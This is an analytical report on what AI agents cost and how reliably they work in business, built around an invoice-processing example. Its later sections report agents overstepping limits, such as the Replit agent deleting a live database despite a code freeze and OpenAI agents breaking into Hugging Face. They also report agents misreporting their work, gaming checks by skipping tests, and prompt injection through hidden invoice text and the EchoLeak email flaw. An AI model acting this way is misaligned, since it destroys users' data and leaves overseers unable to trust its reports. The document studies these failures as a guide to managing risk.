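Charging per seat suits products whose users each consume a modest and predictable amount, as people chatting with a language model mostly do. Bai and colleagues argue that agents don't fit this pattern, because even a simple task can use many tokens. They expect charging by usage to remain the most practical option until someone can predict costs better. The drawback is that the firm pays for failed runs as well as successful ones.

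*The token bill comes due* (Bellan, 2026), a TechCrunch article, describes companies that signed up in early 2025 for subscriptions offering unlimited use for a fixed fee, and a year later were trying to work out where their money was going. A fixed fee protects the customer only until the contract ends. An employee of the travel company Priceline told Bellan that a routine renewal with Cursor, which makes AI coding software, came back at four to five times the old price.

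Charging by result shifts the risk of high token costs to the AI supplier, which can do the most to control them because it chooses the model and designs the harness. In the invoice example, the supplier would need at least $2.35 per accepted invoice to cover its tokens, and would presumably want more for taking on the risk. The firm would still pay for the review and for any faults that got through. It would also have to define a result carefully, because a supplier paid whenever a reviewer clicks "accept" earns as much from a convincing wrong memo as from a correct one.

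### Budgets that ran out in 2026

The best-known overrun of 2026 was at Uber. According to PYMNTS's *Token Shock Hits Silicon Valley’s Biggest Spenders*, the company used up its annual AI budget by April. Bellan describes that budget more narrowly as the one for AI coding.

Uncertainty about the cost of a single run probably explains little of this. Uber had pushed its engineers to use Claude Code, an agent that writes software, and set up leaderboards to encourage them. Au reports in *Does AI save costs* that adoption rose from 32% to 84% within a few months, and that engineers were using $500 to $2,000 worth of tokens a month. If the budget assumed adoption would stay near 32%, the growth in users alone would have multiplied the bill by 2.6.

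Uber responded by capping spending on the tools. A report discussed by the software developer Willison (2026) put the cap at $1,500 a month for each tool, while SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, describes it as $1,500 per employee, with requests above the limit decided case by case. Willison calculated that an engineer with two tools could spend up to $36,000 a year, about 11% of the $330,000 median pay package for Uber's software engineers in the United States. He thought the cap was sensible and took it as a hint of what the tools are worth to Uber. But a cap shows how much a company is willing to risk, and the value it gets back may be well above or below that amount.

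Uber's managers seemed unsure of the return. The chief executive said that autonomous agents wrote roughly 10% of committed code. The chief operating officer said he could not yet connect such figures to more useful features for customers, and that Uber would weigh token costs against the cost of hiring engineers, as PYMNTS reports.

Meta employees used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days while an internal dashboard ranked employees by consumption. According to SemiAnalysis, some had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens. This is an old kind of incentive failure, and it would have wasted money with any metered service.

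### Whether the price of a task is falling

If tokens are getting cheaper fast enough, overruns like Uber's might solve themselves. Researchers disagree about the rate.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured the cost of reaching a given score on benchmarks (standard tests of AI ability) in science, mathematics and software. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time, so their figures account for newer models using more tokens. Between April 2024 and November 2025, this cost fell by a factor of five to ten a year.

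In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) estimates that the price per token at constant quality fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. A fall by a factor of five would be 80%. He combined 21,024 posted prices with a scale of model ability fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The 95% interval runs from about 10% to 59% a year, and the estimate shrinks when he leaves out six benchmarks that may have been in models' training data. His index did not fall from January to July 2026.

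The two papers' results don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues follow the models that give the best score for the money, so their result applies to a buyer who always switches to the best value. When they included all models, the fall in price was smaller by almost a factor of two. Zhu covers the whole market at list prices, and measures the price of tokens rather than of finished work.

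The price of a completed task matters most to the firm paying for it, but Zhu's data cannot show whether that price rose or fell. One of his series rises, another falls, and every interval includes zero. The main reason is that he had only one count of the tokens each model uses per task, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to all the earlier months. The first version of his paper, from August 2026, reported a per-task result, which he withdrew in the revised version.

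A later report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023 across five benchmarks, according to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*. In their example, the cost of answering a doctoral-level science question at a given accuracy fell from $0.30 to $0.0004 in under 18 months. Like Gundlach and colleagues, they follow the cheapest model that reaches each score, and they acknowledge that real users save less because they don't switch models constantly. The fall also slows, from 66% a quarter when a level of performance is new to 32% a quarter two years later, as Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports.

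A firm that keeps the same model gets very little of this saving. Zhu found that the posted prices of existing models fell only about 7% a year, and that almost all the savings came from new models that do more for a similar price. If a firm always moves to the most capable ("frontier") model, its bill may rise. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of running frontier models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the models got larger and did more reasoning.

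Firms also give agents longer tasks as the models improve. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that this explains the rise in cost per task. It estimates that frontier models cost roughly 3% as much as people on tasks at their 50% time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The estimate leaves out review and repair, and a firm will spend a good deal on both if its agent has a 50% success rate.

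The argument over prices matters little for the disputed invoice. If m fell by a factor of 13, from $2 to about 15 cents, an accepted result would cost $23.71 instead of $25.88.

### Equipment, wages or a bought-in service

Ransbotham and colleagues hold that agents' large initial costs and varying running costs fit neither equipment budgets nor wages. But firms already budget for services whose costs vary. They rent cloud computing, which is billed by use, and hire contractors by the hour without knowing how many hours a job will take. They can also pay a contractor a fixed fee for finished work, which is a form of charging by result. Firms could budget for agents as bought-in services too.

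The cost of an agent is only loosely comparable to a cloud bill. A cloud bill mostly follows customer demand and programs that the firm wrote or chose, while an agent determines how much it consumes as it works. In that respect it is more like a contractor paid by the hour. But a good contractor gives a usable estimate and tells the client if the job turns out to be much larger, whereas the models that Bai and colleagues tested gave estimates that were too low and often kept working on problems they could not solve.

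A firm can make up for much of that in the harness. It can stop a run that reaches $5 and pass the invoice to a clerk, which is easier than stopping a contractor halfway through a roof. Ouyang and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a limit that changed with the forecast. The runs used 21.3% fewer tokens than under a fixed limit, and just as many finished. They have not shown the same saving in live work.

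Ransbotham and colleagues are more convincing about the initial investment. The firm usually rents the model, so it owns only the connection to its accounting system, its written instructions and perhaps a set of past invoices with known answers for testing. A better model can make all of these more useful, but a replacement can also make the instructions work less well and force the firm to test everything again. Spreading the cost over five years, as a firm might for a machine, therefore seems risky. Firms have this problem with ordinary software too, but usually less often.

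Whether the firm should wait depends on whether it expects cheaper tokens or better work. Free tokens would save it $2.35 on each disputed invoice, while raising the chance of sound work from 0.8 to 0.9 would save $7.50. If a clerk could settle the same dispute for $24, including the cost of the clerk's own mistakes, the agent would be more expensive than the clerk at today's assumed quality, even if its tokens cost half as much. The improvement in quality alone would make the agent cheaper than the clerk.

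## Uneven ability and uneven improvement

The disputed invoice example used a single probability, 0.8, that the agent's work would be sound, and a better model might raise it to 0.9. In a real accounts department, that probability would differ for each kind of invoice, and staff would struggle to use the figure for one kind to estimate the figure for another.

How well a person does one task is usually a good guide to how well they will do similar ones, because people tend to learn the easy version of a job before the hard one, and what makes a task hard for one clerk mostly makes it hard for the next. A language model learns from text and, in recent years, from practice on tasks that a program can grade. Its strengths depend on what the text covered well and which tasks the program could grade, and these may not be the tasks a clerk finds easy. For example, two invoices may look alike to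 a clerk, but the model may have trouble with one because its table runs over a page break.

### The consulting experiment

This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier", a term from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, which reports an experiment by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. It first appeared as a working paper in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published it in March 2026, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026).

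The researchers randomly assigned 758 BCG consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and brief training in how to use it. On tasks within the model's abilities, consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality. On a business problem that the researchers had chosen to be beyond those abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it.

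Dell'Acqua and colleagues stress that such tasks can belong to the same piece of work and seem about equally difficult. The consultants were working in their own field, but many still relied on GPT-4 when it was wrong.

The experiment does not show how much consulting work GPT-4 could not do, because the researchers chose the hard problem. Newer models can also do much that GPT-4 could not. The consultants could overrule the chatbot, but nobody can overrule an agent working alone until its work reaches a reviewer.

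### Newer measurements

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often the company's own agents succeed at its internal research tasks. Their success rate is 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, but 35% for launching those runs and 25% for writing the software that serves finished models to users. An engineer who can tell whether a run is going well can usually start one too, so a manager who had seen the agents only monitor runs might greatly overestimate how well they launch them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives broader categories from the same report, with 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are OpenAI's estimates about its own product, and some of the spread may reflect differences in difficulty, since launching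 a run could be a bigger job than watching one.

Tasks that are harder for people tend to be harder for AI models too. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, timed skilled people on a varied set of mostly software tasks and then gave the tasks to models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. This holds across a range from seconds to many hours, but it can fail within a narrower range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption of a steady relationship. It found that difficulty for the models barely rose with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a 25-minute task was hardly harder for them than a 3-minute one.

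Much of the work on invoices probably takes a clerk between 2 and 30 minutes. If Fithian's result for software also applies to invoices, a clerk's sense of which ones will take longer is of little use in predicting which ones the agent will get wrong.

Improvement has also been uneven. METR published new results in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present them in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* as evidence that abilities are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes continued exponential gains in some abilities and weaker results on tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than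 people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. It works well in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to confirm. If so, an invoice agent should improve quickly at matching amounts to orders and more slowly at deciding whether to believe a supplier's explanation for a price rise.

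### Two research projects, finished and rejected

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested both kinds of ability within one job. They took the research questions behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the findings. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and credit for renting processors. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

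The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, an agent traced the fault to a missing directory and fixed it. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the harness, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial data sets, gave up on them when early results were poor, and then presented the weak negative results as findings. AI reviewing tools raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

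Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues also asked their collaborators what they expected. Nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve, but this did not happen. So people who study AI agents professionally also misjudged what the agents could do.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI system had written them, and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The researchers include Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that AI is a "normal" technology, and readers may want to allow for that. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness failed in much the same ways, and the rejections look deserved based on the published reviews.

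Most accounts payable work resembles the engineering in this study much more than the research. The exception is a dispute in which someone has to recognise that a line of inquiry isn't working and start again. An agent that does every other part of the job well might still be bad at this.

### Peak ability and reliability

Peak ability is the hardest task an agent can sometimes do, and reliability is how consistently it succeeds on tasks of the same kind. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of settling a given dispute and each attempt is independent. In five attempts, it has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A supplier's demonstration usually shows that an agent can do a task, but the accounts department needs to know how often it will succeed.

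METR's time horizons combine the two. METR runs each model six times on each task, fits a curve relating success to the time a skilled person needs, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's values for the first three models below. The last row shows METR's figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
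|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | At least 16 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes |

Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, the length of task it can complete with an 80% success rate, is at most a fifth of its 50% horizon. The two horizons can also grow at different rates. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled, while the 80% horizon grew by four minutes.

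Any single row is weak evidence on its own. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A notice added to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* with the Mythos result warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR had at the time. METR also finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends over the years, which suggests that reliability improves but stays well behind peak ability.

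A firm that pays invoices would want a success rate closer to 99%. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, but one can be estimated by extending its curve. The curve makes the odds of success equal to (H/t)^b, where H is the 50% horizon and t is the length of the task. For Mythos Preview, H is 16 hours, and the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, gives a b of about 0.84. Odds of 99 to 1 then correspond to a task of about four minutes. This estimate is unreliable, because Fithian found task length almost uninformative in this range, but it does show that an agent with a 16-hour horizon is far from being able to do tasks of that length dependably.

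Results from real workplaces are lower still. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time inside those companies (the 80% horizon). His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. He also gives the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview as 4 hours.

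Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length. METR times people who are new to the task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks are also self-contained, with results that a program can check, and METR itself found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result. "Wrong" seems too harsh a word for the charts, since METR was open about measuring something else. Still, a firm planning how much work to hand over should probably start nearer to Naam's numbers.

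An agent with a 50% success rate can be reliable on some tasks and fail consistently on others. According to METR, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that knew which tasks were which could delegate the first group and keep the second for its staff. But all these tasks take people similar amounts of time, so the firm can't tell them apart by length and has to test the agent.

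*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) draws on safety-critical engineering to break reliability into properties that a firm could test. Consistency means that the agent handles the same invoice the same way each time. Robustness means that a crooked scan or a reworded instruction makes its work only slightly worse, if at all. Predictability means that the agent can identify the invoices it is likely to get wrong and hold them for a clerk. According to the paper, greater capability does not automatically improve reliability, so a firm has to measure reliability separately.

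### Errors over fifty steps

Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability p and one bad step ruins the result, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. The figures in the last column below apply if the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its own errors.

| Success per step | 4 steps | 50 steps | 50 steps, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
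| 99.9% | 99.6% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 96% | 61% | 95% |
| 95% | 81% | 8% | 78% |

An agent that looks excellent on routine four-step invoices could therefore fail on 40% of fifty-step disputes, even if it is just as reliable at each step. To finish 99% of those disputes when no errors are repaired, it could make only one error in about 5,000 steps.

The middle columns are calculated on the assumptions that steps fail independently and that the agent never recovers. Both are false to some degree, and they matter a lot.

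If an agent gets each step right with probability p and repairs a fraction c of its errors, the chance of a lasting error at each step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − c). But an agent can also introduce errors by changing steps that were right. An agent with 99% success per step that repairs nine in ten of its errors has a 95% chance of getting through fifty steps without a lasting error. If it also spoils one in 200 of the steps it got right, that chance falls to 74%.

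An agent is much more likely to repair an error when it gets a signal that something went wrong. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied fixed crashed machines, and one caught a statistical mistake that had briefly reversed its main result. They were much worse at recovering from a poor research design, even when reviewers pointed it out. In accounts payable, the payment system will reject a date in the wrong format, and the agent can try again. If the agent picks the wrong purchase order and the amount happens to match, no error message appears, and every later step builds on the mistake.

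The agent's errors are not independent, because some invoices are much harder for it than others. Suppose it gets every step right on nine invoices in ten, and 90% of steps right on the rest. Its average is still 99% of steps, but it now finishes about 90% of fifty-step tasks, compared with 61% if the errors were spread evenly. It fails on almost every task in the hard group.

METR's horizons suggest that real failures cluster like this. If an agent had a constant chance of failing for each minute of a task, its 80% horizon would be 32% of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 that would be almost four hours, but the measured figure is 70 minutes. The agent's success rate drops early because it fails at some fairly short tasks, then declines slowly because it can do some long ones. METR's early impression was that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps. That probably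 still explains some failures, but task length alone does not explain these results.

### When the supplier replaces the model

A firm can learn where its agent is weak by keeping records. After a few thousand invoices, the firm may know that the agent's work on split deliveries needs checking and that it has trouble with a particular supplier's scans. When the model's vendor releases a new version, some of what the firm has learned stops being true.

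The figures below are invented, for a month with 1,000 invoices.

| Kind of invoice | Number | Old model correct | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 900 | 96% | 99% |
| Split delivery | 60 | 80% | 85% |
| Disputed | 40 | 70% | 45% |
| All | 1,000 | 94% | 96% |

The new model makes fewer errors in total, 40 instead of 60, but its errors on disputed invoices rise from 12 to 22. If a mistake costs $50 on an ordinary invoice and $500 on a disputed one, the firm's losses rise from $8,400 to $11,900. Anyone who looked only at the bottom row would switch to the new model and miss this increase. A clerk who had stopped double-checking disputes because the old model was fairly good at them would also be checking the wrong invoices.

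OpenAI met a similar problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. On 28 September it said it had shelved the release. The model had become better at finishing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before the job is done, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. But it was worse at staying within its authorised scope. It sometimes carried on without asking for permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and did so more than its predecessor.

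Both accounts rest on the Wall Street Journal's reporting and give no rates, so the size of the decline is unclear. OpenAI also caught it before customers had the model. The case is still useful because the improvement and the decline seem related. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a difficult balance between keeping an agent within its scope and letting it push through obstacles. If an invoice agent that used to stop at a locked supplier record were given a more persistent model, it might look for another way in, even though it would have improved by most benchmarks.

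Employees do not usually change like this. A clerk who gets better at disputes rarely forgets how to handle routine invoices, and a manager's correction tends to last. Despite bad months and the occasional bad habit, an employee's record last year is generally a guide to this year. Changing the model is more like replacing the clerk with someone who has the same job title and the same notes. If the firm runs the same agent in several offices, every office gets the new model on the same day.

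The old model's record still has some value, since successive models from one supplier probably share many strengths and weaknesses. The firm can use that record to decide what to test in the new model, but not to predict the results, so it needs new evidence before giving the agent back any authority the old record had justified.

### Retesting after a change

To retest, the firm starts with past invoices for which it knows the right outcome. It should choose enough of each kind, because a random sample of 50 from the hypothetical month would contain about two disputed invoices, far too few to reveal the drop in accuracy on them. With 50 disputed invoices, the old model would get about 35 right and the new one 22 or 23, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

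The firm then runs both models several times on each invoice, in a copy of its accounting system that can't send payments. Repeated runs show which invoices the new model always gets wrong and which it gets wrong occasionally. The most useful result is a list of the invoices that the old model handled correctly and the new one does not, because an average score doesn't show them. At $2 a run, five runs on 200 invoices cost $2,000 for each model, plus the time spent reading the results.

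The GPT-6.1 Astra case suggests adding tests in which the right action is to stop. The firm can lock a record the agent seems to need, remove an approval, or give the agent a login with more access than the task requires. Someone should then use the system's own logs to check what the agent did, because a model that oversteps may also misreport its actions.

If the new model passes the test on old invoices, the firm can run it on live invoices alongside the old model before switching, using only the old model's output. This can catch some problems that the test missed, because new invoices will contain things that the old ones didn't. Some suppliers let customers stay on an older version for a while, which gives the firm time for this trial.

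New versions arrive quickly. METR added three successive OpenAI models to its chart between early February and mid-April 2026, and by late November OpenAI had released a successor to the shelved model, Astra 6.2, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*. A firm that finds testing every version too expensive can skip some, as long as its supplier still offers the one it has tested.

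## How delegated work goes wrong

Retesting an agent on past invoices mostly catches the kinds of mistakes the firm has already seen. To guard against others, it can study how agents have failed elsewhere. Six failures matter for work that ends in a payment. An agent may faithfully carry out a bad instruction, act beyond the authority its owner intended, or report work as done when it is not. It may satisfy a measure but miss its purpose, or follow malicious instructions in a document it reads. The same error may appear in every copy of the agent at once.

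Employees and ordinary software also fail in several of these ways, and firms have checks to catch such failures. For a manager, a failure is new if those checks would miss it.

### What users report

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures from the point of view of the people who delegate the work. The researchers are from Georgia Tech and Microsoft, which sells agents. They collected 163,487 posts that 82,951 people wrote in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. They looked for "delegation failures", in which an agent departs from the user's expectations about how to carry out a task. For example, it counts as a delegation failure if an agent rewrites files nobody asked it to touch while trying to fix a program, but not if it only fails to fix the program.

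The researchers read 120 posts and drew up a first list of categories. A language model then searched samples of up to a tenth of the posts for failures missing from the list, and the researchers reviewed its suggestions until it found nothing more. This added six categories, bringing the total to 23, in seven groups. Finally, a language model sorted the whole collection and identified 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers compared its labels with their own on 95 posts. On average across the categories, 95% of the labels it applied were right, but it found only about two-thirds of the failures.

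| Group | Share of reported failures | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and resources | 29.0% | Ran on without progress (15.4%), used far more than the task warranted (9.1%), stopped too early (4.5%) |
| Instructions and plans | 26.8% | Ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected course or agreed plan (11.5%), made a plan the user did not expect (1.8%), failed to adapt when circumstances changed (0.5%) |
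| Misreporting | 17.3% | Misreported its own actions (10.3%), the state of the files or systems it worked on (3.2%), its tools (3.1%) or what a source contained (0.8%) |
| Limits of authority | 15.7% | Did work outside the task (7.5%), took a consequential step without asking (4.2%), bypassed a security control (1.3%), asked when it should have gone ahead (1.2%), left its assigned role (0.8%), gave other agents too much work or access (0.6%) |
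| Social norms | 6.8% | Showed unwarranted confidence (3.6%), gave way to the user against the evidence (1.4%), flattered or apologised too much (1.3%), rated its own work too highly (0.5%) |
| Exposing information | 2.5% | Disclosed data to people or systems that should not have had it |
| Gaming a measure | 1.9% | Passed a check without achieving its purpose |

Over the 18 months, failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of all failures to 21%, while the share involving stopping and resources rose by about 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models got better at following instructions and that users then gave them larger tasks, where waste matters more.

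Reddit posts are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does, so the researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users in July and August 2026. When asked to recall an example, only 36 of them described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read scenarios for five categories and said whether anything similar had happened to them. For every category, at least one participant said it had. The correlation between how often participants had encountered a category and its rank on Reddit was only 0.03.

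Between 14 and 17 people rated each category, so the survey gives only a rough ranking. Fifteen of 17 had seen an agent defer to them despite contrary evidence, and 11 of 17 had seen one keep running without making progress. Five of 17 had seen an agent bypass a security control, 4 of 17 had seen one game a measure, and 1 of 14 had seen one expose information. Some of the low counts may be too low because failures went unnoticed, since participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to spot.

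Participants also described how they responded to a failure, or how they would respond. The most common longer-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions, at 36% of the total. Some restricted the agent's permissions, especially when it had overstepped its authority. Others checked its work by hand, especially when it had misreported something or gamed a measure. One participant discarded all of an agent's changes, redid the repair by hand, and from then on read the actual changes instead of the agent's summary. People who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest restricting permissions than people who had experienced one. Changing instructions is probably popular because it is quick, but in 13% of the reported failures the agent ignored an instruction it already had.

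Research on these problems is thin. Mittal and colleagues found 214 papers, benchmarks, workshops and similar items that dealt with them in some form, but only 20 concerned agents acting on a user's behalf.

The 23 categories include overstepped authority, false reports and gamed measures. There is no separate category for faithful execution of a bad instruction, and hostile text and errors shared across copies do not appear at all. These gaps are little evidence of how common such failures are, because most of the posts came from communities that discuss coding or running models on one's own computer, and someone supervising a single agent is unlikely to see the same error in a hundred copies. Failures in the table's largest group, stopping and resources, would mostly raise the invoice agent's running costs rather than cause a wrong payment.

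### Carrying out a bad instruction

An instruction always leaves something out, and the model fills the gap with whatever its training and the documents at hand make likely. Suppose a manager tells the invoice agent to clear the backlog of unmatched invoices. The agent could do this by investigating each invoice, matching each to the nearest open order, or rejecting them all. Only someone who knows the firm can be sure which the manager meant.

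Some Meta employees had agents do research for hours just to use up tokens, and the agents carried out the pointless instruction. The nearest human equivalent is a temporary worker who does exactly as told and is afraid to ask questions. The software equivalent is a spreadsheet formula that adds up the wrong column for years. Someone can find the formula's error by reading it, but can learn how an agent interpreted "clear the backlog" only from what it does.

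The O'Reilly essay describes agents as "directable to a fault", yet ignored instructions and departures from the expected course make up almost a quarter of the failures in the Reddit data. Both may be right, because an agent that never questions an instruction can still lose track of it many steps later. Users who gave a bad instruction may also blame themselves and not post about it, so the Reddit data may undercount those failures. If agents are getting better at following instructions, as the trend suggests, a larger share of the remaining failures will come from the instructions themselves.

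### Acting beyond the authority intended

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a platform that lets people create software by describing what they want. After nine days of work, according to SaaStr, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a ban on all changes, and had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters. SFist (2025) reported that he had also told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

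The freeze existed only as text in the agent's instructions. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both development and live data, so an agent working on the code could also change or delete customer records. Lemkin's team had not realised this. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the company had no way to keep development and live data separate, according to Runtime's *The dark side of the AI coding boom*.

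Lemkin is the only source for much of this story. The Stack noted that he had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and thought "production" overstated what was a quickly built test project. But Masad confirmed the central fact, that the agent had deleted data from the production database, and called the deletion "unacceptable". NDTV reported that he also offered a refund and promised a postmortem.

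Replit began rolling out separate databases within days. According to its documentation, a published app now uses a live database while the project editor works on a development copy, so changes made during development do not directly affect customers' data. Replit also promised a mode in which the agent can discuss plans but not change code. Tessl, which sells software for coding with agents, reports that Replit later released this mode. SaaStr credits the separate databases with removing the main danger but doubts that a planning mode can enforce a freeze.

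An instruction can make an agent less likely to do something, but the agent can still do it unless its permissions prevent it. Eleven warnings may well have made the deletion less likely, but a database login without permission to delete would have ruled it out. A firm can apply the same distinction when it decides what its invoice agent can access or change.

*OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* (Washenko, 2026) covers OpenAI's official report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The break-in was outside the scope of the agents' test. Unlike Lemkin, who found out quickly, OpenAI established only about a week later that its own agents were responsible. The June 2026 access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, raises the same concerns about scope and late detection.

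Employees overstep too, as when a buyer splits an order to stay under a signing limit. The usual software equivalent is a script that someone runs on the live database by mistake. A script carries out only the steps in its code, while the buyer and the agent can both look for a way around an obstacle. The buyer, though, usually knows that splitting the order is forbidden and could lose their job over it.

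### Reporting work as done when it is not

An agent writes its report as it writes any other text, by generating words that are likely given the record so far. Reports at the end of a task usually describe success. Unless the harness makes the agent check, nothing compares the report with the files or accounts. One Reddit user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged, although it had reported updating them all. Misreported actions were the fourth most common of the 23 categories.

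After the deletion at SaaStr, Replit's agent falsely wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, would not work. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself, but according to SaaStr's account, the false information nearly prevented him from doing so. Replit's quick-start guide had described the rollback feature all along, according to The Stack.

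SaaStr says the agent tried to conceal what it had done. But the same account lists the agent's lack of access to Replit's backup documentation as a cause, which suggests a confident guess more than a cover-up. Lemkin's other allegations, that the agent produced fake data and reports to hide bugs, are harder to explain this way. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" after its database queries came back empty, and several news reports repeated this as an admission. But that statement is also generated text, and it is no more reliable about the cause than the agent's claim about rollbacks was about the state of the database.

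Replit's changes included giving the agent access to the documentation. Users still need to know how recovery works because, according to Replit's current documentation, a rollback leaves databases unchanged by default and restoring live data is a separate procedure. Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge such a claim and check it himself.

An agent may report work it hasn't done, just as a clerk may say that a letter went out when it is still in a drawer, or a backup program may log a success without having saved anything. Questioning is more likely to reveal a clerk's false report than an agent's, so a manager who wants to know whether an agent emailed a supplier should check the mail server's log. The error can compound if the agent's next steps depend on a reply to an email it never sent.

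### Satisfying the measure instead of the purpose

If someone gives an agent a measure to improve, the easiest way to improve it may not serve the measure's purpose. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because it rewards a model for passing a check, and some ways of passing are easier than doing the work.

Mittal and colleagues quote a user who judged a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets. The agent began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed their problems were fixed. Another user asked an agent to make some failing software tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped. The researchers call this category "deceptive optimization", but an agent can do either of these things without intending to deceive.

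If a firm judges an invoice agent by how many disputes it closes each week, the agent could accept the supplier's figure every time. The manager would see the backlog shrink and might not notice the problem until the year's spending came in too high. This failure is hard to catch from a dashboard because the dashboard shows the number the agent has improved.

People often do this, as the Meta employees did with their leaderboard. The nearest equivalent in older software is a recommendation system that maximises clicks and fills the page with misleading headlines. Mittal and colleagues found few reports of the problem, but most users of coding agents do not set numerical targets for them. The problem could be more common in offices that set such targets.

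### Following hostile text in a document

The model reads the firm's instructions and the documents as one long text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell the firm's instructions from a stranger's. This leaves it open to the prompt injection that the O'Reilly essay warns about. For example, an invoice might contain a line in white text on a white background stating that the finance director has already approved it and that it needs no matching.

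In June 2025 the company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind, which it called EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and files. An outsider could send an email whose text led Copilot to pass on private data, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.
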